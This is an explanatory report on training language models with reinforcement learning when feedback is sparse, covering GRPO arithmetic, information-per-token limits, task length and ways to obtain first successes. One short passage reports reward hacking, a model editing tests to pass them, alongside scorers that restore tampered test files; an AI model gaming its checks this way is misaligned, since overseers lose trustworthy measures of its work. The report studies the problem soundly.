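# Learning from sparse, late or missing feedback in AI training

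## How AI training uses feedback, and what makes feedback sparse

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries a task, something outside the system scores the result, and the training process changes the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method predates chatbots by decades, and Patel and AJ (2025) note in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that it lay behind the programs that mastered chess and Go. They also credit it with the rise of "reasoning" models, language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer.

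A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. The reward is a score for what the policy does. In chess the reward is easy to determine, because every game ends and the rules fix who won. It is harder to determine for most work that people would like AI systems to do. A reward is sparse when it is zero, or carries no information, for most steps or most attempts.

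### Fixing a bug, once round the loop

Suppose a user of an open-source program reports that one of its functions crashes on an empty list. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on reports like this in *SWE-Master*, and their set-up fairly represents the whole training loop.

The model receives the bug report and a copy of the program's code inside an isolated container. In each turn, it writes some reasoning and issues a command, such as opening a file, changing a line or running a script, then reads the result. The attempt ends when the model submits its changes or hits a limit, which Song and colleagues set at 150 turns or 90 minutes.

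The patch is then scored with two sets of tests for that bug. One set fails on the broken code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and the other already passes and should keep passing. If every test passes, the reward is 1. Otherwise it is 0, so a patch that passes nineteen of twenty tests gets the same reward as an empty one. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes the precautions for this kind of scoring. The scoring program starts a fresh container, resets the code, applies the model's patch, restores the original test files in case the model changed them, and then runs the tests.

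The model attempts each bug several times so that the training process can compare the attempts. Song and colleagues ran four attempts at each bug, and Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, ran eight. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random, according to its own probabilities. The training process then adjusts the weights to make the choices in successful attempts more likely, and the updated model attempts the next batch of bugs. In Zhu and colleagues' baseline run, which trained a model with 32 billion weights, one such round took about 39 minutes, and the model reached its best score after 410 rounds, or eleven days.

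Song and colleagues tested their model on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. Their starting model solved fewer than 10% of them. Training it to imitate successful attempts by two stronger models raised this to 57.8%. Reinforcement learning then added 3.6 points, or about 18 more issues, bringing the total to 61.4%. A smaller model improved from 27.6% to 33.4% in the same way. These gains are modest, and most of the improvement came from imitation. Imitation also gave reinforcement learning a better starting point, with the average reward already at about 0.35 early in that stage.

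When a program checks each result in this way, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. A checking function returns a fixed positive number if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. For a maths problem, the function extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one; for an instruction such as a length limit, it tests whether the text complies. For software bugs, the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) rates running the tests as the most faithful reward and recommends less resource-intensive substitutes only as supplements.

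### What pretraining has that reinforcement learning lacks

Before any of this, the model is pretrained to predict the next token of existing text. At each position, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more likely. A page of a thousand tokens therefore yields about a thousand corrections. Each correction includes the right answer, which comes from the text itself, so nobody has to grade the predictions.

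*DeepSeekMath* (2024) compares several training methods exactly by writing them as one formula. In each method, the update is a sum over tokens. Each token contributes a change to the model's weights that would make that token more probable, multiplied by a coefficient. When a model learns from text that somebody else supplied, the coefficient is 1 for every token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself, and the coefficient depends on the reward.

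So the bug-fixing model may write tens of thousands of tokens and get back a single 1 or 0. The next section calculates how much less information this carries than a page of corrections. A 0 also doesn't include the correct patch. Reinforcement learning can only grade what the model produces, so if the model never produces a good patch, there is no good patch for training to make more likely. The advantage is that nobody needs to write the answer beforehand, as long as there is a way to recognise a good one.

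### The update as a formula

The rule that turns rewards into changed weights is the policy gradient. It fits on one line, in essentially the form that *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) gives it:

θ ← θ + η · (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here θ stands for the weights and x for the task. The model has made G attempts, yᵢ is one of them, and π(yᵢ | x) is the probability the model gave it. The gradient ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction to move the weights to make that attempt more probable, and η is a small number that sets the length of the step. The verdict affects the update only through the advantage Aᵢ, which is how much better the attempt did than expected. The rule makes better-than-average actions more probable and worse-than-average actions less so, which is close to how *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes it.

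Training could use the raw reward in place of Aᵢ. With rewards of 1 and 0, failures would then add nothing to the sum and only successes would change the weights, which would still raise the pass rate on average. But subtracting a baseline, here the expected reward, reduces the random variation around the average direction without changing that direction, as Bay and Yearick (2026) note in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The average direction stays the same because the probabilities of all possible attempts must add up to one, so a push that favours every attempt equally cancels out.

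An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets the baseline by training a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second model and uses the average reward of several attempts at the same task as the baseline. The full GRPO formula also caps how far one update can move a token's probability and penalizes drifting away from a reference model, but neither addition changes the basic arithmetic.

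### Eight attempts by hand

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the empty-list bug and two pass the tests. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Each success has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each failure has an advantage of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, so the eight advantages sum to zero. This update makes every token in the two successful attempts somewhat more probable and every token in the six failures somewhat less probable, though the rest of the model's training also affects these probabilities. If all eight attempts had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the weights would not have changed.

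That is the simple form. The original GRPO and many later versions also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they vary. For this group the standard deviation is √(2 × 6)/8, or about 0.43. A third variant compares each attempt with the average of only the other seven, which multiplies every advantage in the simple form by 8/7 and changes nothing else.

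| | Reward | Minus group average | Also divided by standard deviation | Minus average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 2 successes | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 | +0.86 |
| Each of the 6 failures | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.29 |

Within a single group, dividing by the standard deviation only makes the step larger. The division matters more between groups because it changes their relative weights. Bay and Yearick prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of a group's update is proportional to the standard deviation with the division and to its square without it. With the division, a bug that the model fixes once in eight attempts (standard deviation 0.33) gets about 66% of the weight of one that it fixes four times in eight (0.50). Without the division, it gets about 44%.

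Sources disagree about whether to keep the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls it a source of "difficulty bias" and removes it, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that dividing by a very small number can make training unstable. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that without the division, a problem with a few right answers among many wrong ones counts for less, and the model may have the most to gain from those rare successes. Both bug-fixing projects above, Song's and Zhu's, leave the division out.

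### Four troubles, and a fifth inside every long attempt

The worked example was an easy case because two attempts succeeded, and the tests were correct and ran within minutes. People who call feedback "sparse" may mean any of several different problems, and it is useful to distinguish them.

**Success is rare.** A padlock stays shut for every wrong combination, so someone who has forgotten the code can't tell which digit to change. Software bugs are often like this for a given model. When Song and colleagues ran their stronger models several times on each bug, the models either succeeded consistently or failed consistently on most bugs.

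**Feedback can arrive late.** A gardener who tries a new way of pruning an apple tree in winter must wait until autumn to count the apples, and by then has pruned everything else the same way. In AI training, part of the delay is the time a model takes to attempt the task. Patel and AJ observe that tasks in which a model operates a computer often run for several hours, and that longer tasks slow down every round of training. The rest of the delay is the time it takes for results to appear after the attempt. A model may write a marketing plan in a minute, but it may take a year of sales to show whether the plan worked.

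**The reward is often wrong.** A model that loses reward for correct work may learn to stop doing it. In the *SWE-Master* project, around a fifth of attempts early in training ran out of time, turns or tokens before the model had submitted anything, and so earned 0. When Song and colleagues tested the code left behind by these attempts, 24.3% of it fixed the bug. If both figures hold for the same stretch of training, roughly one attempt in twenty was wrongly given 0. Song and colleagues blame the zeros for a decline in average reward that ended in the collapse of training. They responded by submitting the unfinished code automatically and giving half the reward if it passed.

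Errors in the model's favour are at least as much of a problem. Patel and AJ describe how Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2025, sometimes edited the tests to make them pass instead of repairing the code. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A bad patch can also pass without any tampering. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) attributes a substantial share of the reported successes on SWE-bench, the benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified comes, to weak tests or leaked answers, which is a reason to read the percentages above with some caution.

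**Sometimes there is no verdict.** Someone who turns down a job never finds out how it would have gone, and a letter of condolence will probably get thanks whatever its quality. Patel and AJ give writing and strategy as examples of work with no clear right answer for a program to check. They think reinforcement learning can still handle such work with another model as judge, but the feedback is then the judge's opinion rather than a result.

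These problems need different solutions. If success is rare, making eight hundred attempts instead of eight will help, but it won't shorten the wait when a market takes a year to respond. If the feedback is consistently wrong in one direction, more attempts reinforce the error. Real tasks also combine these problems. For example, most new businesses struggle, their outcomes take years and depend partly on luck, and a plan that no investor funds never produces a result.

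A reward that comes only at the end of an attempt doesn't show which steps mattered, even if it is frequent, prompt and correct. Suppose that in one of the six failed attempts at the empty-list bug, the model opened the right file and found the faulty line, but then wrote a poor fix. The attempt's advantage of −0.25 applies to every step, including the ones that found the fault. The training code in *One Tool Is Enough* (2025), for a model that searches through code repositories, likewise computes one advantage per attempt and copies it to every step. Over enough attempts, good steps should receive a higher average advantage than bad ones, because they appear more often in successes. With 150 turns in an attempt, though, this can take a great many attempts. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and found the same complaint throughout, that a single final reward becomes less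 informative as the task gets longer. Their finding comes from reading the literature rather than from measurement, but it is consistent with the arithmetic.

The rest of this report is about whether a system can improve at a task when it seldom or never gets feedback on how its work turned out.

The following sections cover the problems in the order that someone training such a system would meet them. They start with how to measure how much a model can learn from a task's feedback, how to get a model its first successes on tasks it almost always fails, and how to trace those successes to particular steps in a long attempt. They then cover tasks that no program can check, where another model must do the scoring, and tasks with no known answer, where the model has to reward itself. Later sections discuss checking both kinds of substitute reward for errors, and outcomes that trainers can only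 wait for. The last sections cover what more computing power can achieve under these limits, and how fast AI can improve where feedback is slow.

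## Measure how much a task's feedback can teach

The most a model can learn from a pass-or-fail result depends on how often it passes. Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An event with probability q carries −log₂ q bits, so less likely events carry more information, and a one-in-a-thousand event carries about 10 bits.

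### The most that one verdict can carry

Let p be the pass rate, the probability that one attempt at a task succeeds. A success carries −log₂ p bits and a failure carries −log₂(1 − p). Successes make up a fraction p of the attempts and failures the rest, so the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt on average. It reaches that maximum at a pass rate of 50%, where either result carries one bit. At a pass rate of 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits but comes only once in a hundred attempts, so successes add 0.066 bits to the average. Failures carry about 0.0145 bits each and add another 0.014, for a total of about 0.08 bits per attempt.

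Suppose the model sees the correct answer, as it does at every token of pretraining. If it had given that answer a probability of p, the answer carries −log₂ p bits of information.

| Pass rate | Average bits from a pass/fail verdict | Bits from the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10 |
| 0.001% | 0.0002 | 16.6 |

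When the success rate is above 50%, the verdict teaches more than the correct answer, because failures are rarer and therefore more surprising. Below 50%, the correct answer teaches more, and the gap widens quickly as the success rate falls. The bottom row roughly describes an untrained model guessing one token out of 100,000.

A rare success is as informative as a correct answer from somebody else, but the model has to find it. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post that proves several of these limits for a simplified task, points out that a model with a pass rate of 1% needs about a hundred attempts to produce one correct example. That averages to less than one bit of information per attempt, so training a model to imitate its own successes doesn't escape the limit.

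H(p) plotted against the pass rate is a wide arch that peaks at 50%. On a logarithmic scale, the arch becomes a narrow bump at the right-hand end. The logarithmic scale gives a fairer picture of training if each tenfold gain in pass rate takes about as much training as the one before. A model that starts at 1 in 100,000 needs five tenfold gains to reach 100%, and only the last offers around half a bit or more per attempt. Even there, the figure drops again as the pass rate nears 100%. If later gains take more training than earlier ones, a larger share of the training falls in the useful range.

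GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so a group of eight changes the weights only if it contains both a success and a failure. At a pass rate of 50%, more than 99% of groups contain both, but only about 8% do at 1%, and fewer than 1% do at 0.1%. At these low pass rates, most groups contribute nothing, and a few change the weights sharply in favour of a single lucky attempt.

An update to billions of weights can carry less than one bit of information about the task. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes a short proof. In the policy gradient formula, the training program can compute the gradient for each attempt before the tests have run. Only the advantage depends on the test result, so multiplying the gradient by the advantage adds no information beyond that result.

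Comparing several attempts adds limited information, at least when a task has a single correct final answer. Suppose eight attempts produce three different answers. Either one of the three is right or none is, so there are four possible results, and feedback on the whole group carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Eight different answers would carry at most log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. *sft v rl* gives the general limit as log₂(M + 1) bits for M different answers.

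A richer reward can carry more information, up to T bits if it marks each of T tokens right or wrong. Thinking Machines Lab warns that the limit of one bit per attempt may apply only to policy gradient methods. A model fixing a bug reads error messages and test output as it works, and training it to predict that text could teach it something even when the patch fails. The methods in the previous section use the text only as context for the model's next action.

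### How little that is per token

Longer attempts need more computing power, so trainers care about bits per token as well as bits per attempt. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated both in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025).

Ord first estimates how much information a model gets from each token in pretraining. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so identifying one takes about 16 bits if the model knows nothing about which are common, and about 11 if it knows how common each one is. The preceding text makes the next token more predictable still, and Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining. As a check, he divides GPT-4's capacity by the size of its training data. He assumes it has about 10¹² weights, which hold 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens.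 This also gives 3 bits per token.

That check is weaker than it looks. It counts every bit of memory a weight occupies, but Thinking Machines Lab cites research in which networks could store about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, GPT-4 had room for only about 0.2 bits per token.

Ord's example of reinforcement learning on long reasoning is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME mathematics competition. A later version wrote about 23,000. Each attempt receives one verdict, so the feedback provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens.

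For long agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions on its own, Ord uses tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR allowed OpenAI's o3 model about 16 million tokens per task, including both what it read and what it wrote. With that allowance, o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that o3 wrote about a million tokens per task, which gives less than 1 bit per million tokens. Models have since taken on much longer tasks, so the figure for the most capable models is probably lower now.

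Pretraining at 3 bits per token therefore offers at least 30,000 times as much information per token as long reasoning does, and at least 3 million times as much as long agent tasks. At 0.2 bits per token, the ratios are still about 2,000 and 200,000. Ord gives a range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 for the ratio. These figures assume a pass rate near 50%. At a 1% pass rate, reinforcement learning would offer about one-twelfth as much information per token.

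Ord presents these numbers as upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Partial credit could raise the limit for reinforcement learning. In theory, a score stored as a 32-bit number could carry 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. He also accepts that some bits are more valuable than others. It is almost always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded, while much of the information in pretraining is detail such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

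### Why a few bits can go a long way

Reinforcement learning often improves a model within tens or hundreds of updates, although these ratios alone suggest it should barely work. In *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a Stanford course project from 2026, Gernitis trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on competition mathematics for 100 updates of 16 attempts each. Those 1,600 verdicts carried at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, about as much as two or three lines of plain text. Accuracy on problems outside the training set rose from 37.5% to about 52%. Thinking Machines Lab counts 5.3 million attempts in the much larger training run of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sister model of DeepSeek-R1. At one bit each, that comes to less than 0.7 megabytes.

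Ord's last caveat partly explains this. People want the model to succeed at the task, and the verdict measures that success directly. Pretraining text also contains information about how to succeed, but it is mixed with spelling, tone, trivia and everything else needed to predict the next token. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that repeated attempts separate the useful information from the rest. Whatever helps an attempt succeed repeatedly appears alongside high rewards, so its effect on the weights accumulates, while irrelevant habits appear alongside high and low rewards alike, so their effects cancel. A model that imitates a worked solution has no such way to separate them, so it has to absorb the author's phrasing along with the reasoning.

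How much feedback a model needs also depends on what it can already do. A pretrained model can do most of the steps in a school maths problem and sometimes puts them together correctly, so a few thousand bits of feedback may be enough to make it do so reliably. An untrained network would need far more to learn English, which is why reinforcement learning on language models starts from a capable base model.

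None of this refutes Ord's estimate, because he counts the bits that training supplies, while the reply is about how many the model needs. His count explains why a model that never succeeds learns nothing, and why long tasks use so much computing power for each improvement. The reply explains how 200 bytes of verdicts could add 15 points of accuracy, which Ord's count doesn't. But it gives no way to tell in advance how far a base model is from a new skill, so we can't use it to predict where the quick gains will stop, or how reinforcement learning will do on work that the base model has hardly begun to learn. Ord guesses that the gains will be narrow, which a later section discusses.

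### How few weights the change needs

If the verdicts carry so little information, a small change to the model should be able to store all of it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can test this because it freezes the model's weights and trains only a small addition to them, called an adapter. Each large grid of weights W becomes W + BA, up to a scaling factor, where B is a tall, narrow grid and A is a short, wide one. The rank is the number of columns in B. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, and the adapter for a Llama model with 8 billion weights has about 3 million weights.

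Thinking Machines Lab used reinforcement learning to train that model on two sets of maths problems, and a rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as training every weight. In imitation training, however, small adapters fell behind training every weight once the data exceeded what they could hold. The bit count fits these results, because about 10,000 problems in the harder set, with 32 attempts each, give at most 320,000 bits, roughly a tenth of the number of weights in the adapter.

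Morris and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights by adjusting only thirteen numbers, which take up 26 bytes in total. Each number scales a fixed random pattern of changes across the network. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 76% to 91%, and reached 95% with 120 numbers. Training the model to imitate worked solutions instead gave only 83% with thirteen numbers and 84% with 120.

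Some of that 15-point gain may come only from learning the expected format, since the untrained model already scores 88.2% on GSM8K under a different set-up in the same paper. But training thirteen numbers also helped on harder problems, raising the average across six maths benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training every weight raised it to 55.2%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training mostly changed its style, for example by making its answers longer. They tested only mathematics, and Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models, which may have been pretrained on similar problems.

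*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) starts with a model that has already finished reinforcement learning. An adapter with less than 0.5% as many weights as the base model learned to copy that model from only 100 problems, and it matched that model's accuracy on two maths benchmarks. This suggests that the change made by reinforcement learning was small, but it doesn't show how hard the change is to find without a finished model to copy.

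The adapter results are better evidence that the base model was close to the target than that each attempt taught it one bit. If the amount of information determines how large an adapter has to be, a reward on every reasoning step or every token should require a larger adapter than a single reward at the end. Gernitis tested this in 54 runs and found that a rank-1 adapter did about as well as full training with all three kinds of reward. The test was small, with random error of about five points in each accuracy figure, and the runs may have been too short to fill even the smallest adapter.

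### What length does to the signal

Long tasks use more tokens and lower the pass rate. Suppose a task has n independent sub-problems, the model solves each with probability 0.9, and the reward is 1 only if it solves them all. The pass rate is then 0.9ⁿ.

| Sub-problems (n) | Pass rate | Most bits per attempt | 0.9^(n/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.53 | 0.35 |
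| 50 | 1 in 194 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 1 in 38,000 | 0.0004 | 0.005 |

A task with a few sub-problems is more informative than one with a single sub-problem, which is too easy. With 100 sub-problems, though, the model solves 90% of them on average but almost never earns a reward, because it has to solve them all. At 500 tokens per sub-problem, the reward provides about one bit of information per 110 million tokens, far less than Ord's figure for agent tasks. This rate is very sensitive to the model's reliability. A model that solves each sub-problem 99% of the time completes all 100 in 37% of attempts, which is close to ideal for learning.

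The last column comes from a theorem in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that when only the final result is rewarded, the signal-to-noise ratio shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2), where p is now the probability of solving one sub-problem. This ratio is the size of the average update divided by its random variation from one sample to the next.

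The reward alone shows where the square root comes from. If the pass rate of the whole task is q = pⁿ, a reward that is 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise has an average of q and a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)), which is close to √q when q is small. The ratio of the average to the standard deviation is then about √q, or p^(n/2). Fu and colleagues do the same calculation for the update, measured along any fixed direction in the weights. Its average is proportional to n·p^(n−1) and its variance, for long tasks, to n²·p^(n−2). The factors of n cancel when the average is divided by the square root of the variance, so this ratio also scales as p^(n/2).

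Averaging over more attempts reduces the noise only by the square root of their number. To keep the signal-to-noise ratio steady, the number of attempts has to grow as 1/pⁿ. At p = 0.9, going from 20 sub-problems to 100 takes about 4,600 times as many attempts, each five times as long.

The proof assumes that p is the same for every sub-problem and stays fixed, and that success on one is independent of success on the others. It also uses the raw reward with no baseline. Omitting the baseline matters little on hard tasks, because the baseline is the average reward, which is close to zero on those tasks. The independence assumption is more doubtful, because a programmer or model that runs the tests halfway through can find and fix an early mistake, and one misunderstanding can spoil ten steps at once. The theorem describes how the ratio changes with length, not its value for any particular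 task, so the values in the table are useful only for comparison with each other.

Fu and colleagues' experiments partly support it. In one, a model had to solve n separate arithmetic puzzles and earned a reward only if all were right. The advantage of giving partial credit grew roughly exponentially with n, in line with the theorem. In another, they generated maths problems with increasingly long chains of reasoning and trained on each length for 400 million tokens. With a reward only for the final answer, the success rate rose from 13.4% to 68.4% on 8-step problems, from 5.6% to 8.4% on 16-step problems, and from 5.6% to 9.1% on 24-step problems.

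The starting rates in that second experiment don't follow pⁿ. If 8 steps succeed 13.4% of the time, 24 independent steps should succeed about 0.2% of the time, not 5.6%. Lucky guesses at the final answer could explain the difference. They would also help explain why training achieved so little, since rewarding a guess doesn't teach the reasoning. Whatever the cause, a 5.6% pass rate didn't guarantee that the model would learn.

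### What to measure before training

A trainer can estimate the pass rate by running the model several times on each task before training. The trainer needs the rate for each task because the average over all tasks can mislead. If a model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, its average is 50%, which looks ideal, but the verdicts carry no information. Song and colleagues' bug-fixing models came close to this pattern.

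Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, can show this unevenness. Before training, Gernitis's model solved about 30% of problems with one attempt and 64% with eight. If every problem had been equally hard, eight attempts would have solved about 94%, so there must have been many problems that the model almost never solved. Pass@k can also suggest how much the model could gain from training. After training, the model's most probable answers were right about 52% of the time, close to the 54% it had solved with four attempts before training.

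Very low pass rates take many attempts to measure. Fu and colleagues built one training set from problems that their base model failed 16 times out of 16, but a model with a 17% chance of solving a problem will fail all 16 attempts about 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a pass rate is below 1% takes about 300 straight failures.

The same test runs also show the number of tokens per attempt. Gernitis's model averaged 791, so its verdicts carried at most about one bit per 900 tokens, much better than Ord's figure for long reasoning. These runs should use the token limit planned for training, because a tight limit can turn successes into failures. On the problems Fu and colleagues selected, the base model passed 0.4% of the time with a limit of about 8,000 tokens and never with half that.

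Delay limits the number of training rounds more than the number of attempts, because attempts can run side by side. If each verdict in Zhu and colleagues' eleven-day run had taken a day to arrive, the run's 410 rounds would have taken more than a year.

Finally, the trainer should check a sample of verdicts by hand to see how often the verifier is wrong, and in which direction. Suppose it misjudges 10% of attempts, good and bad alike. At a pass rate of 50%, the verdict carries 0.53 bits instead of 1. At 1%, it carries about 0.025 bits instead of 0.08, and, worse, eleven out of every twelve rewards go to wrong answers. Out of 1,000 attempts, 9 of the 10 correct ones pass, along with 99 of the 990 wrong ones.

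## Get the first successes on tasks the model almost always fails

When every attempt in a group fails, every advantage is zero, so GRPO learns nothing from the task, even though the group used as much computing power as any other. If each of K attempts succeeds independently with probability p, all of them fail in a fraction (1 − p)^K of groups.

| Pass rate | Groups of 16 with no success | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success |
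|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3% | 9 |
| 10% | 18.5% | 29 |
| 1% | 85% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

Such groups are common. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 35% of tasks gave no signal in training runs on models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), a model with 4 billion weights made 32 attempts at each of about 17,000 maths problems and solved fewer than half of the problems even once. The model also has the most left to learn from the problems it didn't solve.

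### How older systems got their first reward

This problem arose in reinforcement learning long before language models. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player scores nothing until the character has climbed down several ladders, jumped over a rolling skull and reached a key. A program that presses buttons at random almost never gets that far. Researchers therefore added a reward for reaching screens the program had rarely seen, so it had something to learn from before it scored any points. A later system, Go-Explore, kept a record of the situations it had reached, returned to a promising one and explored from there, so it didn't have to get through the difficult opening by luck every time.

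Hindsight experience replay, from 2017, changes the goal after the attempt. If a robot arm is supposed to push a puck to one spot but pushes it to another, the training program relabels the attempt as a success at reaching the other spot. This works when any result could have been the goal. It doesn't help much with software, because a patch that fails to fix one bug rarely fixes another.

Go programs such as AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against copies of themselves. Both sides are about equally strong, so even an untrained program wins about half its games, and its opponent improves as it does. This keeps the pass rate near 50%, where each verdict carries the most information. But self-play only works when the task is a contest, so it doesn't help with a task like fixing a bug, which is just as hard when the model is weak.

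Language models explore by picking tokens at random, so the nearest thing to an exploration bonus is a reward for keeping the next-token probabilities spread out. Qu and colleagues tried this on maths problems that their model had failed in all 128 attempts. They also tried loosening GRPO's cap on how far one update can raise a token's probability, so that a rare success would count for more. Neither change made more problems solvable than plain training did. Both spread the probabilities so far that the model's exploration became close to random, and choosing tokens more randomly seems to be a poor way to find a missing mathematical idea.

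Qu and colleagues also trained the model to get at least one success per group instead of the highest average, but this did worse than the ordinary reward. This method still needs a success, and it gives failed attempts some of the credit for that success, which weakens the contrast between successful and failed attempts.

### More attempts, or fewer tasks

Making more attempts works if the pass rate is low but not negligible. At a pass rate of 0.1%, though, it takes about 3,000 attempts to be fairly sure of one success, and each attempt may run to thousands of tokens.

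Zhang and colleagues save computing power by making extra attempts only where they are needed. The model first makes eight attempts at each task. If all eight fail, it makes two more at a time until one succeeds or the budget runs out. This raised the proportion of tasks with at least one success by 26%. The whole method used about 48% less computing power than ordinary GRPO with 16 attempts and was slightly more accurate, but much of the saving comes from updating the weights on fewer than five attempts per task instead of 16.

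When a task has no successes yet, Zhang and colleagues replace the measured pass rate of 0 with a cautious estimate. After eight failures the estimate is 10%, so each failure gets a small negative advantage and the update is no longer zero. This probably achieves little when the model can't do the task, because the effects of penalising every attempt equally cancel out on average, as they do when every attempt is rewarded equally.

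Extra attempts are more useful if they differ from the ones that failed. In *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2025) show the model the wrong answers it has just given to a maths problem and warn it not to repeat them. For a model with 8 billion weights, this beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 5.0 points across six benchmarks with one attempt per problem, and by 10.0 points with several. Extra attempts without the list of wrong answers scored about two points below ordinary GRPO. The method needs a way to check answers but no worked solutions. It should help most when the model keeps giving the same few wrong answers.

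Many trainers instead drop every task whose attempts all failed. This fills each update with tasks the model can learn from, but the model still has to make the failed attempts first. If 35% of tasks turn out to be useless, the model has to attempt about 1.5 times as many to fill an update. Dropping tasks also means the model doesn't learn from the hardest ones, unless the trainer brings them back once the model has improved.

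### Easier tasks alongside hard ones

An easier task can supply the first success. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested this on a puzzle that needs no outside knowledge. Numbered points form a star with ten branches of ten points each. The model reads a list of the connections between points and has to write out the path from the centre to a given tip. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights never solved it.

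Four training methods failed to change that, and none earned a single reward. One was a plain policy gradient, two added rewards for intermediate steps (covered in the next section), and one rewarded the model for getting at least one success in a group of attempts. All four did learn a smaller version with three branches of three points, which the model could solve about 20% of the time before training. The step rewards failed on the large version because they estimate a step's value by finishing the attempt from there several times, and those attempts all failed too.

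Prakash and Buvanesh then went back to the plain method and made half of the training puzzles easier, with five branches of five points. The model learned to solve both sizes. Other easy puzzles didn't work. When the easy half had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer. When the branches had only two points, it learned to look the answer up in the list without searching. In both cases the average reward stayed near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. An equal mixture of all four sizes worked, so a trainer with a range of difficulties may not need to know in advance which one will work.

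Adding easier tasks had the opposite effect on maths problems. Qu and colleagues trained their model on 256 hard problems, and its pass rate on them rose from 0.6% to 13.6%. When they added 256 problems the model already solved about 30% of the time, the pass rate on the hard ones reached only 8.2%. With about a thousand easier problems, it reached 2.2%. They attribute this to "ray interference", the tendency of training to keep improving a model on tasks that already produce rewards, at the expense of tasks that haven't yet produced any.

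The two results are compatible if the effect of easy tasks depends on how much they have in common with the hard ones. The five-branch puzzle needs the same search as the ten-branch one, and a model that Prakash and Buvanesh trained only on five-branch puzzles solved about 65% of the ten-branch ones. Two competition problems may share only their notation. Qu and colleagues found some direct support for this by training on one hard problem and one easy problem at a time. An easy problem with similar wording slightly sped up learning on the hard one, while an equally easy but unrelated problem slowed it considerably.

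### Teach the material first

Some tasks need knowledge the model doesn't have, so neither luck nor practice on easier tasks will produce a success. The natural remedy is further pretraining on textbooks, code or worked examples from the same field, because it gives the model feedback on every token, however low its pass rate on the task. This requires suitable text to exist already.

The style of that text also matters. When Qu and colleagues trained their model to imitate human solutions to the hard problems, its pass rate on them was 2.0%, compared with 13.6% with plain reinforcement learning. Its score on the AIME 2025 competition fell from 48% to 34%. They attribute these poor results to the difference between how people write up a proof and how the model reasons. But imitation was the most helpful step in Song and colleagues' bug-fixing project, where the examples were attempts by other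 models in the same set-up.

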